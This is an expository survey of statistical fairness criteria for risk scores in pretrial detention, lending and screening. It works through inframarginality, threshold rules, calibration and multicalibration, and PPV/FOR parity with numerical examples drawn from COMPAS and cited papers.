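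Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants. Every defendant has either a 10 percent or a 50 percent risk of committing a violent crime, and the court detains those whose risk is above 25 percent.

| | Risk of 10% | Risk of 50% (all detained) | Would offend | Would not offend | Detained among those who would not | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80 | 20 | 18 | 82 | 10 | 12% |
| Group 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 25 | 36% |

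The court treats equally risky people identically, but a harmless member of group 1 is three times as likely to be jailed as a harmless member of group 0, because more members of group 1 are above the threshold and half of the people above it are harmless. To lower group 1's false positive rate to 12 percent, the court would have to release 33 of the group's 50 high-risk members while still detaining everyone with the same risk in group 0. To raise group 0's rate to 36 percent instead, it would have to jail about 21 members of that group who have a 10 percent risk.

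Equal base rates would not solve this. Suppose everyone in a third group has a risk of 18 percent. The group has the same base rate as group 0, but the court detains nobody in it, so its FPR is zero. The FPR depends on the whole distribution of risk in a group, and two groups are unlikely to have exactly the same distribution.

Error rates can differ between groups even when a court applies the same standard to everyone. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The marginal cases, meaning the people right at the threshold, show which standard the court applies, but an error rate also depends on everyone further from the threshold.

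Comparing false positive rates (FPRs) can even suggest bias against the wrong group. Suppose the court discriminates against group 0 by also jailing ten of its low-risk members, but no low-risk members of group 1. About nine of the ten are harmless, so group 0's FPR rises to 23 percent. That is still well below group 1's 36 percent, so anyone comparing error rates would conclude that the court was biased against group 1.

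Researchers who study human judges or police officers cannot observe the standard these people apply, so they have to infer it from such statistics. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that anyone with access to an algorithm's rule can compare the thresholds directly. Others also distrust error rates as a test. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that most other researchers do not use unequal false positive rates to measure racial bias.

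Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) showed in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a decision maker can equalize false positive rates by making its predictions worse. Hardt and colleagues had defended equalized odds by arguing that it rewards a decision maker for better predictions about the group it predicts badly. In Broward County, predictions were slightly better for black defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, but their false positive rate was still much higher. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. This pushed scores toward the middle, so fewer people remained above the threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

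That is a good argument against equal false positive rates alone, but a weaker one against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. If predictions for black defendants are close to chance, the court detains those who would offend and those who would not at nearly the same rate. If it can still tell the two apart among white defendants, the true positive rates would differ even when the false positive rates are equal.

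Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn against using the FPR to measure how well a group fares. Suppose police arrest another 70 members of group 1 for minor drug offenses. None of them would commit a violent crime, and the court releases them all. The group is worse off, but its FPR falls from 36 to 18 percent because the number of harmless defendants has doubled.

### One threshold as equal treatment

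Under a single threshold, two people with the same risk get the same decision, whatever their race. With race-specific thresholds, a court may release a black defendant and detain a white defendant who is equally risky. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that American courts would probably review such a rule under their strictest constitutional standard. Economists call it "taste-based discrimination" when a decision maker applies a stricter standard to one group at a cost to its own objective. A single threshold rules this out only if the score uses the relevant information about everyone, because a calibrated score can still hide discrimination.

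*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) discusses the same point as a general critique of group fairness, under the name "latent affirmative action". Any group criterion may end up giving some groups an advantage, and separate thresholds break the rule that people with equal risk should be classified the same way. The paper adds that treating individuals alike is not enough to make a model fair either.

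Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that separate thresholds can also harm both groups. They suppose that the best threshold in Broward County is 25 percent. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for black defendants. (Their text reverses the two figures, but their explanation that white defendants face too strict a threshold fits only the order given here.) White defendants with risks between 17 and 25 percent would be jailed even though the benefit is too small to justify it. Black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 percent would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect the added crime to fall mainly on black communities, since most violent criminals know their victims.

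The black defendants who go free clearly gain, but their communities lose only if the added crime does more damage than the detentions would have done. That condition follows from setting the best threshold at 25 percent for everyone.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people how fair they found equal and unequal accuracy in a hypothetical system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race is 88 percent accurate, and a model trained only on the second is 78 percent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems, one with 88 percent accuracy for both races, one with 83 percent for both, and one that kept the 88 and 78 percent. Participants who saw a difference between the separate models tended to rate the system that preserved it as fairer, but they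 preferred equal accuracy when they saw no difference or had no information about the separate models.

This gives the single threshold only modest support. Many participants came from a university's computer science mailing lists and from data science groups, and the scenario does not involve jail. The paper is also inconsistent about the role of training data. Its abstract reports that participants accepted gaps more readily when these matched an imbalance in the data, but its introduction reports the opposite.

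### What the single threshold leaves out

Corbett-Davies and Goel report that police rearrested 21 percent of black defendants in Broward County for violent offenses, against 12 percent of white defendants. They accept that past discrimination helped produce this difference, but argue that it does not make estimates of a person's present risk inaccurate. A critic can agree and still argue that an accurate estimate does not show that the person should be detained. If earlier injustice raised a group's risk, a single threshold leads to more detention of that group, and detention may itself make people more likely to offend later.

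Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in lending, where preferential loans to minorities might lead to a more productive distribution of wealth in the long run, a benefit that immediate utility does not include. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Hu and Chen's hiring model, in which separate thresholds encourage an underrepresented group to invest in training until separate thresholds are no longer necessary.

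The objective also assigns every detention the same cost, k. Huq (2019), a coauthor of the 2017 paper, later argued that the racial fairness of algorithmic criminal justice should be judged by the net burden it places on a minority. If detaining a member of one group does more damage to families and neighborhoods, k might be 0.35 for that group and 0.25 for the other. The best rule, p > k, then has two thresholds even with no fairness constraint. The case for a single threshold therefore depends on costs being equal, which is an empirical claim about communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal costs could justify separate thresholds. But there is no reason why thresholds based on those costs should also equalize false positive rates, so this objection does not support the error-rate criteria.

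Even with equal costs, somebody has to choose k. A correct estimate that a defendant has a 20 percent risk does not settle whether the court should detain them. In Broward County, the detention rate of 30 percent came from the COMPAS categories, not from the harm of detention. A higher threshold would jail fewer harmless people of every race. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) makes this choice explicit. It keeps one threshold for everyone to comply with discrimination law, but chooses its level by weighing missed high-risk cases, the number of interventions, and the largest gap between groups in true positive rates.

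A court can also change what happens to people above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision instead of jail, which would make each false positive less harmful. Mayson, in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever it can. If a high score leads to help with housing or treatment, a higher false positive rate may even benefit a group.

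All these calculations assume that the number of people who would offend is fixed, but people may respond to the rule. Someone considering a crime has more to lose if courts detain offenders much more often than innocent people, so deterrence depends on the gap between the true and false positive rates. In a model where people decide whether to offend in this way, equal error rates can minimize crime when a uniform risk threshold does not. How much this matters for pretrial detention depends on whether defendants know the rule and react to it.

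### From a single threshold to consequences

In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommended treating people with similar risks similarly in most cases. The 2023 version of their paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues), puts more weight on the consequences of decisions and less on following any fixed rule. The kind of constraint it criticizes still has support outside universities. For example, a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

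Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues begin with decisions whose burdens and benefits fall on the same person. Their example is diabetes screening, based on a sample of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent, they test 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Thresholds of 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans would bring both shares to 75 percent, but some Asian patients would then miss a test worth having, and some white patients would have one that is not worth the trouble.

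This is a stronger case against parity than the one from pretrial detention. Each patient wants the test exactly when their own risk is high enough, so a single threshold gives every patient the best decision for them. Defendants do not want to go to jail at any level of risk. A single threshold in court balances the defendant's freedom against other people's safety, so it does not serve everyone it is applied to.

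Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the best unconstrained rule violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that distributions drawn at random would have zero probability of producing exact parity. The theorem has little bearing on practice because it counts even a tiny gap as a violation. It does not show how much a clinic would lose by narrowing a large gap to a small one.

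Their other main case is college admissions, where places are limited and the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else is admitted. Suppose a committee wants a class that is academically strong and includes many students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagree about how to balance these goals. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues show that every efficient policy admits the strongest applicants first within each group. The thresholds may differ between groups, depending on how much weight the committee gives to each goal. In this case they accept group-specific thresholds, as long as the committee chooses them for their results and not to equalize a statistic.

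They then ask whether an efficient policy can satisfy the usual criteria. With two groups, the college has two thresholds to set, and the number of places imposes one condition on them. Equalized odds adds two more, which makes three conditions on two numbers. For almost every population, no pair of thresholds meets all three, and a college that satisfies equalized odds some other way could have admitted a stronger class with more students from the disadvantaged group. Statistical parity and equal false positive rates each add only one condition, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy one or the other.

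*The Pokémon Theorem* derives a lower bound on the errors that equalized odds can require when base rates differ. Under equalized odds, the gap between the groups' detention rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. A small gap in detention rates therefore means the court can hardly tell offenders from other defendants. In the two-group example above, the base rates are 30 and 18 percent, and 24 percent of all defendants would offend. If a court satisfies equalized odds and keeps the detention rates within 3 percentage points of each other, TPR − FPR is at most 0.25. At least 0.24 × (1 − 0.25), or 18 percent, of its decisions are then wrong, compared with 24 percent if it released everyone.

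## Calibrated scores: what they guarantee and what they leave open

Group calibration requires a given score, such as 0.4, to correspond to the same risk in every group. A single threshold treats equally risky people alike only if the scores meet this requirement. Some defenders of COMPAS argued that algorithmic fairness concerns only calibration across groups. COMPAS does well by that standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended.

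The philosopher Brian Hedden supports part of this view with an imagined case, which *People are not coins* (2022) retells. Everyone gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses the labels as its predictions. Nothing about this seems unfair. Yet if people are sent to two rooms and the labels are spread differently in each, the predictor violates ten of the eleven fairness criteria Hedden examined, all but calibration, even when the average label is the same in both rooms. *People are not coins* replies that a label describes one person's coin, while a defendant's risk score comes from data about other people, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still matter for defendants.

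Others doubt that even calibration is always necessary for fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that we don't usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and argues that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that the answer varies from case to case.

### Why accurate prediction brings calibration with it

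Group calibration costs an ideal predictor nothing. Take all members of one group whose success probability is 0.6, given everything known about them, including their group. Their incomes and credit histories may differ, but each repays with probability 0.6, so 60 percent of them repay. In symbols, with X for the applicant's file and p = P(Y = 1 | X, A),

P(Y = 1 | p, A) = E[P(Y = 1 | X, A) | p, A] = E[p | p, A] = p.

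The bank can therefore keep its best unconstrained rule, which accepts everyone with p above t. The same is true if the bank sees only a calibrated score and the applicant's group, because the score then takes the place of p.

Real scores come from models trained on past cases, usually to make the average prediction error as small as possible. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that this ordinary training already pushes scores toward group calibration. Let f be the trained score. Its excess loss is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of p, and this equals E[(f − p)²]. Its calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the share with Y = 1 among people with the same score and group. That share is itself an average of p over those people, so

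calibration gap ≤ E|f − p| ≤ √E[(f − p)²] = √(excess loss).

A score with an excess loss of 0.0004 is therefore off by at most 0.02 on average. Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers other measures of error, such as the one used in logistic regression, with the square root multiplied by a constant of at most 4.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants, the bound is ten times as large, so a model that is accurate overall can still be very inaccurate for a minority. The excess loss stays high if the model is too simple, if there is too little data, or if group membership affects the outcome but cannot be inferred from the file. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a score based on the record alone is too high for women.

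Training a more accurate model does not bring its scores closer to equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that among people with the same outcome, the average calibrated score differs between groups, and Liu and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the difference. If two equally large groups have base rates of 60 and 30 percent, and the available information leaves 80 percent of the variance in Y unexplained, the group averages for a given outcome lie at least 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 from the overall average for that outcome. No amount of data removes this gap.

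Experiments on the Adult dataset tested both results by predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year from the personal details of 48,842 people. The scores were close to calibrated by sex and by race, and only slightly less so when the model did not use the group variable. With more training data, the difference between races in what a score meant shrank toward zero, while the violation of equalized odds remained. The calibration test was lenient because it checked whether confidence intervals overlapped, and small groups have wide intervals.

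Liu and colleagues conclude that group calibration is an appropriate standard only where we would expect unconstrained learning to be fair anyway. A regulator who requires only calibration is mostly asking for competent modeling.

### From scores to decisions

Calibration determines what each score means, but not how many people receive it. Suppose a bank uses a score that is calibrated in both groups and takes only the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The bank accepts everyone who scores above 0.3, which amounts to 100 people from each group.

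| | Accepted with 0.4 | Accepted with 0.8 | Would repay | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 60% | 10% |
| Group 1 | 25 | 75 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 70% | 10% |

The bank's loans are safer in group 1 because a larger share of the people it accepts there have the top score. The false omission rate (FOR) is the same in both groups only because everyone the bank refuses has a score of 0.1. If there were several scores below the threshold, the FOR would usually differ between the groups too.

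Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that this happens even when the scores are the true probabilities, and that other criteria behave differently. If a score has the same distribution in both groups, any single threshold accepts the same share of each, so statistical parity carries over from scores to decisions. If the score has the same distribution for repayers in both groups, and likewise for defaulters, equalized odds carries over too. Sufficiency does not carry over, so a bank that wants equal PPV and FOR across groups has to change its decision rule.

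Baumann and colleagues trace some confusion in the literature to the difference between scores and decisions. Some authors state that unconstrained learning satisfies sufficiency, while others say that a calibrated tool can violate PPV parity. Both statements can be true if the first is about scores and the second is about decisions.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A decision maker can also discriminate on purpose with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups 20 percent would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose score is above 30 percent. For black defendants, the official uses prior arrests and other information to separate low from high risks. For white defendants, the official ignores this information and gives everyone the group average. With 100 people in each group, the result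 could look like this:

| Score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 100 |
| 40% (detained) | 20 | 0 |
| Would reoffend | 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 | 20 |

The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only black defendants go to jail.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that excludes a group by ignoring information about its members. Suppose black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes with high default rates. A score based only on zip code is calibrated for both races, and the bank can use it to refuse nearly all black applicants, including those with good incomes and credit histories. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood. Ignoring information moves everyone's score toward an average, which helps a group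 whose average is on the favorable side of the threshold and hurts a group whose average is on the other side.

Nobody can tell from scores and outcomes alone whether information about the white defendants was withheld or the court never had it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no organization that has deliberately withheld information, but a careless developer can produce the same result by leaving out a useful predictor. They recommend inspecting the algorithm, and Corbett-Davies and Goel add that developers should consider all available data.

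This advice would stop both the official and the bank, since the relevant information is already on file. It helps less with people on whom the decision maker has never collected good data. The bank in the redlining example loses profit by ignoring income, so it has a reason to stop. Hardt and colleagues want equalized odds to give a bank a reason to pay for better data on a small minority, but a calibration requirement gives it no such reason.

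### Calibration within many groups

The official's scores fail a stricter requirement, multicalibration, which can be checked without examining the model. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. The official's scores are calibrated for white defendants as a whole, but white defendants with many prior arrests reoffend more often than the 20 percent that their scores state.

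Developers can build such a score by repeated correction. They look for members of a group in the collection who share a score that differs from their average outcome, change their score to that average, and search again. Each correction lowers the mean squared error, so the process eventually ends with no large discrepancy left. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that it needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

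The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. If nobody recorded prior arrests, nobody can check calibration for groups defined by them. The collection also cannot include every conceivable group, because the people who will repay and the people who will default are themselves groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within both.

### Adding equal error rates

Because of the same theorem, a calibrated score usually cannot have the same average in every group both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a decision maker can equalize just one of these averages. It defines the generalized false positive rate as the average score among people with Y = 0, and the generalized false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among people with Y = 1. The identity that Kleinberg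 and colleagues used implies that, for a calibrated score, the two rates rise and fall together within each group. A group with a lower rate can therefore match the other group's rate only if its own predictions get worse.

Suppose 40 percent of group 0 would reoffend, and half the group has a score of 0.7 and half a score of 0.1. The group's generalized false positive rate is 0.25. In group 1, where half would reoffend, the rate is 0.28, and the court cannot improve it. Pleiss and colleagues' method gives a randomly chosen fifth of group 0 the group's base rate, 0.4, instead of their own scores. Because these people are a random sample of the group, 40 percent of them would reoffend, so the score remains calibrated.

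| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized false positive rate | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Generalized false negative rate | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The false positive rates now match, but the gap in false negative rates has grown. If the court detains everyone who scores above 0.3, one in five people with a 10 percent risk will go to jail because of the random draw.

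Pleiss and colleagues object to their own solution because it helps nobody in group 1 and burdens members of group 0 at random. They prove that if the original scores cannot be improved, no calibrated score can meet the constraint with lower error rates. Another method might choose the affected people differently, but it would lose at least as much accuracy. The method could not work on the COMPAS data, because matching the rate for black defendants would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than assigning everyone the same base rate. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be best to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

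Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reach a more hopeful result by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. The bank in the earlier example made decisions that satisfied equalized odds but had a different PPV and FOR in each group. If each person's score is the repayment rate for their group and decision, the scores are 0.86 or 0.27 in group 0 and 0.63 or 0.10 in group 1. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 for everyone reproduces the original decisions, so equalized odds still holds.

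In general, the positive predictive value in each group must be at least the threshold t, and the false omission rate must be below t. In the example, any threshold between 0.27 and 0.63 works. A bank that breaks even at 0.7 would refuse everyone in group 1, and would need different decisions to satisfy both criteria, if such decisions exist. More informative data make both criteria easier to satisfy because they raise the ROC curves.

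Pleiss and colleagues measure errors by the average score, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar count only which side of the threshold people are on, so their results do not contradict each other. In the bank example, repayers have an average score of 0.74 in group 0 and 0.52 in group 1, but 80 percent of repayers in each group get a loan. Their error rates therefore differ by the first measure and are equal by the second. With a threshold of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar removed the differences in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated.

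Their method first finds the best feasible pair of error rates. It then changes the original scores as little as possible to produce those rates, partly by randomizing. They also tested a weaker version, which equalizes only the true positive rate, on a national household survey. The outcome was whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, and the groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school. The simulated lender counted a default as ten times as costly as refusing someone who would repay.

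| Rule | Lender's loss | TPR, more educated | TPR, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Equal TPR | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Equal TPR and calibrated scores | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |

Requiring calibration did not increase the lender's loss here, but it did not reduce the cost of equal TPR either. The result also depends on the threshold, because a lender with a different break-even probability may make decisions with unequal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar can allow for a range of thresholds by changing the scores further. The method also requires hiding the original scores from the lender, which could earn more by using them. The court official also hid information from the decision maker, though not for the sake of equality, and a calibration test cannot distinguish the two cases.

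### One predictor for many rules

The best rules under statistical parity or equalized odds depend on the true success probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Recent work shows that a suitably multicalibrated predictor can replace these probabilities if the aim is to do as well as the best rule in a chosen class, such as all rules from a given type of model, rather than the best rule overall.

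An omnipredictor is a predictor that can be turned into a good decision rule for many objectives without retraining. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to problems with constraints in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*. Without a constraint, each decision depends only on that person's score, but a limited budget or a parity requirement makes it depend on everyone else's scores too. Hu and colleagues therefore solve the whole constrained problem in a simulated population where the predictor's scores are the true probabilities. This requires a sample of people, but not their outcomes.

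The best rule under the fairness constraint in the simulation carries over to the real population if the predictor meets two conditions. The predictor must be calibrated within each group, so that any rule based on score and group has nearly the same profit and error rates in the simulation as in reality. Its prediction errors within each group must also be uncorrelated with the decisions of every rule in the comparison class, so that the simulation is accurate for those rules too. The best rule in the simulation then nearly satisfies the constraint in reality, and does about as well as any rule in the class that satisfies it exactly. The result covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The developer must know the groups in advance, but can decide later which of these criteria to use and how much weight to give each type of error.

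Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, obtained a similar result for overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and by sex. The only objective they consider is minimizing errors. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and the obvious approach would compute a separate threshold for each. They show that the bank can instead calculate the threshold for any combination from ten numbers, one per group.

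Training a model to produce equal error rates is not necessarily the best choice, even for a developer who wants them, because it can destroy information needed if the permitted gap or the criterion later changes. A multicalibrated predictor keeps that information, and the decision maker applies the fairness constraint only when setting the decision rule. This approach requires the decision maker to know people's groups and be allowed to use them, but American law forbids using race in consumer lending.

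## Equal predictive value and sufficiency for decisions

A yes-or-no decision satisfies sufficiency when its positive predictive value (PPV) and its false omission rate (FOR) are each the same in every group. Calibrated scores don't ensure this, so the decision rule must be chosen to satisfy it.

### Why a decision should mean the same in every group

People who rely on a decision often don't see the score behind it. In the bank example with equal error rates, 86 percent of borrowers in one group repaid, compared with 63 percent in the other. A landlord who knows these figures and treats a bank loan as a sign of reliability has a reason to prefer borrowers from the first group. The landlord would not have this reason if the PPVs were equal.

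Some organizations already track PPV under other names. Baumann and colleagues point out that the "hit rate" in predictive policing and the click-through rate in online advertising are both PPVs.

A bank can also calculate its PPV from its own records, because it finds out which borrowers repay. It never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't directly check its true and false positive rates. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives this as a reason to prefer criteria based on predictive value. But this reason supports only the PPV half of sufficiency, because the FOR depends entirely on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

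Baumann and colleagues also cite Kasy and Abebe (2021), who argue that PPV parity isn't enough for fairness because it accepts existing differences between and within groups.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for well-behaved scores, using a separate threshold for each group can equalize either the PPV or the FOR, but generally not both. Even when a bank wants to equalize only one of them, its best decision rule can be strange.

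### The largest set of people with a given average

Suppose the bank has chosen a common PPV, v. If it accepts n people whose success probabilities average v, its expected gain is

U = (b + c) × (v − t) × n,

where t is still its break-even probability. As long as v is above t, the bank wants to accept as many people as it can from each group while keeping the average at v. If v were below t, it would lose money on the average borrower, and would accept just one person per group so that a PPV existed at all.

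People with a success probability above v pull the average up and people below v pull it down, and among those accepted the two have to cancel out. Take a group of five people, whose base rate is 0.6:

| Success probability | Distance from v = 0.675 | Accepted? | Distance from v = 0.525 | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.225 | yes | +0.375 | **no** |
| 0.8 | +0.125 | yes | +0.275 | yes |
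| 0.6 | −0.075 | yes | +0.075 | yes |
| 0.4 | −0.275 | yes | −0.125 | yes |
| 0.3 | −0.375 | **no** | −0.225 | yes |

If v is 0.675, the group's average success probability is too low, and the bank reaches the required average by refusing only the person with the lowest probability. If v is 0.525, the group's average is too high, so the bank has to refuse someone with a high success probability, and it can accept four people only by refusing the person with the highest.

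Baumann and colleagues prove this in general for large groups. The average over a whole group equals its base rate. If v is above the base rate, refusing the weakest applicants raises the average to v with the fewest refusals. The largest set with that average is therefore everyone above some cut-off, and the best rule is a lower-bound threshold. If v is below the base rate, refusing the strongest applicants lowers the average to v with the fewest refusals, so the best rule is an upper-bound threshold that accepts everyone below some cut-off. The bank does this calculation for each group at every possible v, then picks the v with the highest total profit.

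If the number of loans is instead fixed in advance, then for a given v, every selection of that many people with the right average earns the same profit. The bank therefore has no financial reason to care who they are or how many come from each group.

FOR parity works the same way, with refusals in place of acceptances. Refusing n people whose success probabilities average w saves the bank (b + c) × (t − w) × n, so the bank wants to refuse as many people as it can at that average. It refuses the weakest applicants as usual if w is below a group's base rate, but the strongest applicants if w is above it. For the five people in the table, an FOR of 0.675 would mean refusing the top four and lending to the person with a success probability of 0.3.

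### How a group's size can reverse its rule

Baumann and colleagues simulated two populations that show when a bank chooses a v so low that it must refuse its best applicants, despite the obvious reason not to. The populations differ only in the size of group 1. In both, the bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.3. The base rate is 0.39 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1. If the bank applies a threshold of 0.3 to both groups, the PPV is 0.51 in group 0 and 0.63 in group 1.

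| | Accepted in group 0 | Accepted in group 1 | Common PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 2: groups of equal size | above 0.44 | above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Population 3: group 1 a tenth the size of group 0 | above 0.37 | below 0.84 | 0.56 |

When group 1 is small, the bank refuses the group's best applicants, about 12 percent of the group, and lends to everyone else in it, including those who will almost certainly default.

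Which common PPV earns the bank more depends on the relative sizes of the groups. In calculations from the distributions that Baumann and colleagues used, a common PPV of 0.60 earns the bank 1.22 per applicant in group 0 and 3.00 per applicant in group 1, while a common PPV of 0.56 earns it 1.35 and 2.27. If the groups are the same size, the higher PPV earns 4.23 for one applicant from each group and the lower one earns 3.62. With ten applicants from group 0 for every one from group 1, the higher PPV earns 15.2 and the lower one 15.8. By choosing the lower PPV in that case, the bank gives up a lot on each applicant in the small group to gain a little on each applicant in the large one. Baumann and colleagues call the result an extreme form of within-group unfairness.

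The rule for equal groups is odd for a different reason, which is that PPV parity makes it harder for members of group 0, the group with the lower base rate, to get a loan. Their cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.44, and the share who get a loan falls from about 65 to 41 percent, while almost everyone in group 1 gets one. Baumann and colleagues expect this to be common in practice, because with a single threshold and similarly shaped distributions, the disadvantaged group tends to have the lower PPV, and the bank can only raise it by being stricter with that group.

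That pattern does not hold in their population 1, where the base rates are nearly equal (0.58 and 0.60). Success probabilities are more spread out in group 0, so group 0 has the higher PPV under a single threshold. PPV parity therefore lowers group 0's cut-off to 0.27 and raises group 1's to 0.33.

### COMPAS with three sets of costs

Baumann and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to ProPublica's data and found the best detention rule for white and nonwhite defendants, whose base rates of reoffending were 40 and 49 percent. Each correct decision counts as +1 and each error as −1, except that one type of error counts as −10 in two of the three settings. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for white defendants.

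| | Both errors equally bad | Wrongful detention ten times as bad | Wrongful release ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| PPV under it | 65% / 68% | 92% / 92% | 42% / 50% |
| FOR under it | 30% / 34% | 38% / 46% | 11% / 11% |
| Thresholds under PPV parity | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.27 / 0.05 |
| Thresholds under FOR parity | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

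The same model satisfies PPV parity almost exactly under one weighting of false positives against false negatives and misses it by eight percentage points under another. Northpointe's defense that COMPAS had similar PPVs and FORs for both races can therefore apply only to a particular threshold, and a court that weighed these errors differently would use a different one.

Some of the constrained rules are drastic. When wrongful release is the worse error, PPV parity leads the court to detain nearly all nonwhite defendants, because their PPV has to fall to 49 percent, their base rate. When wrongful detention is the worse error, FOR parity leads the court to release every white defendant with a risk below 98 percent. Five of the six constrained rules set a higher threshold for white defendants and so make them harder to detain, which is the reverse of what many people would expect from a fairness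 criterion.

All of these rules detain the riskiest defendants, but Baumann and colleagues note that this would not be true in the third setting if the nonwhite group were much smaller.

### When separate cut-offs remain the best rule

Zeng and colleagues give a way to tell in advance that PPV parity won't lead to an upper-bound rule. If the lowest group PPV under the single threshold t is at least as high as the highest group base rate, every best rule under PPV parity accepts the strongest applicants in each group.

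To see why, suppose the common PPV were below the highest base rate. The bank could then accept everyone in the group with that base rate and raise the cut-offs in the other groups until their PPVs matched it. Under the condition, those cut-offs never have to go above t, so the bank would drop only people on whom it loses money and would be better off. It therefore never wants a PPV so low that it has to refuse the strongest applicants.

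The condition always holds if no group's base rate is above t, since everyone accepted has a success probability above t. This covers many lenders, for whom a default costs far more than a repaid loan earns, and employers or schools that can accept only a few of their applicants. The condition isn't necessary for lower-bound thresholds to be best. In population 2 they are best even though the lowest PPV, 0.51, is below the highest base rate, 0.60.

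When the condition fails, the best rule depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose a large group has a PPV of 0.51 under the single threshold, and a small group has a base rate of 0.60. Accepting everyone above a threshold cannot bring the small group's PPV below 0.60, whatever the threshold. If the bank uses this kind of rule for both groups, it has to raise the large group's threshold and refuse many profitable applicants. The proof in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* constructs a better rule, which leaves the large group's threshold at t and accepts everyone below a cut-off in the small group. The bank may lose a lot on each member of the small group, but the total loss is small because the group has few members.

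Zeng and colleagues also calculate how large the majority must be for this argument to guarantee a reversal, but their threshold is very conservative. For the distributions in populations 2 and 3, group 0 must make up about 99.6 percent of applicants, yet in population 3 the reversal already occurs at 91 percent.

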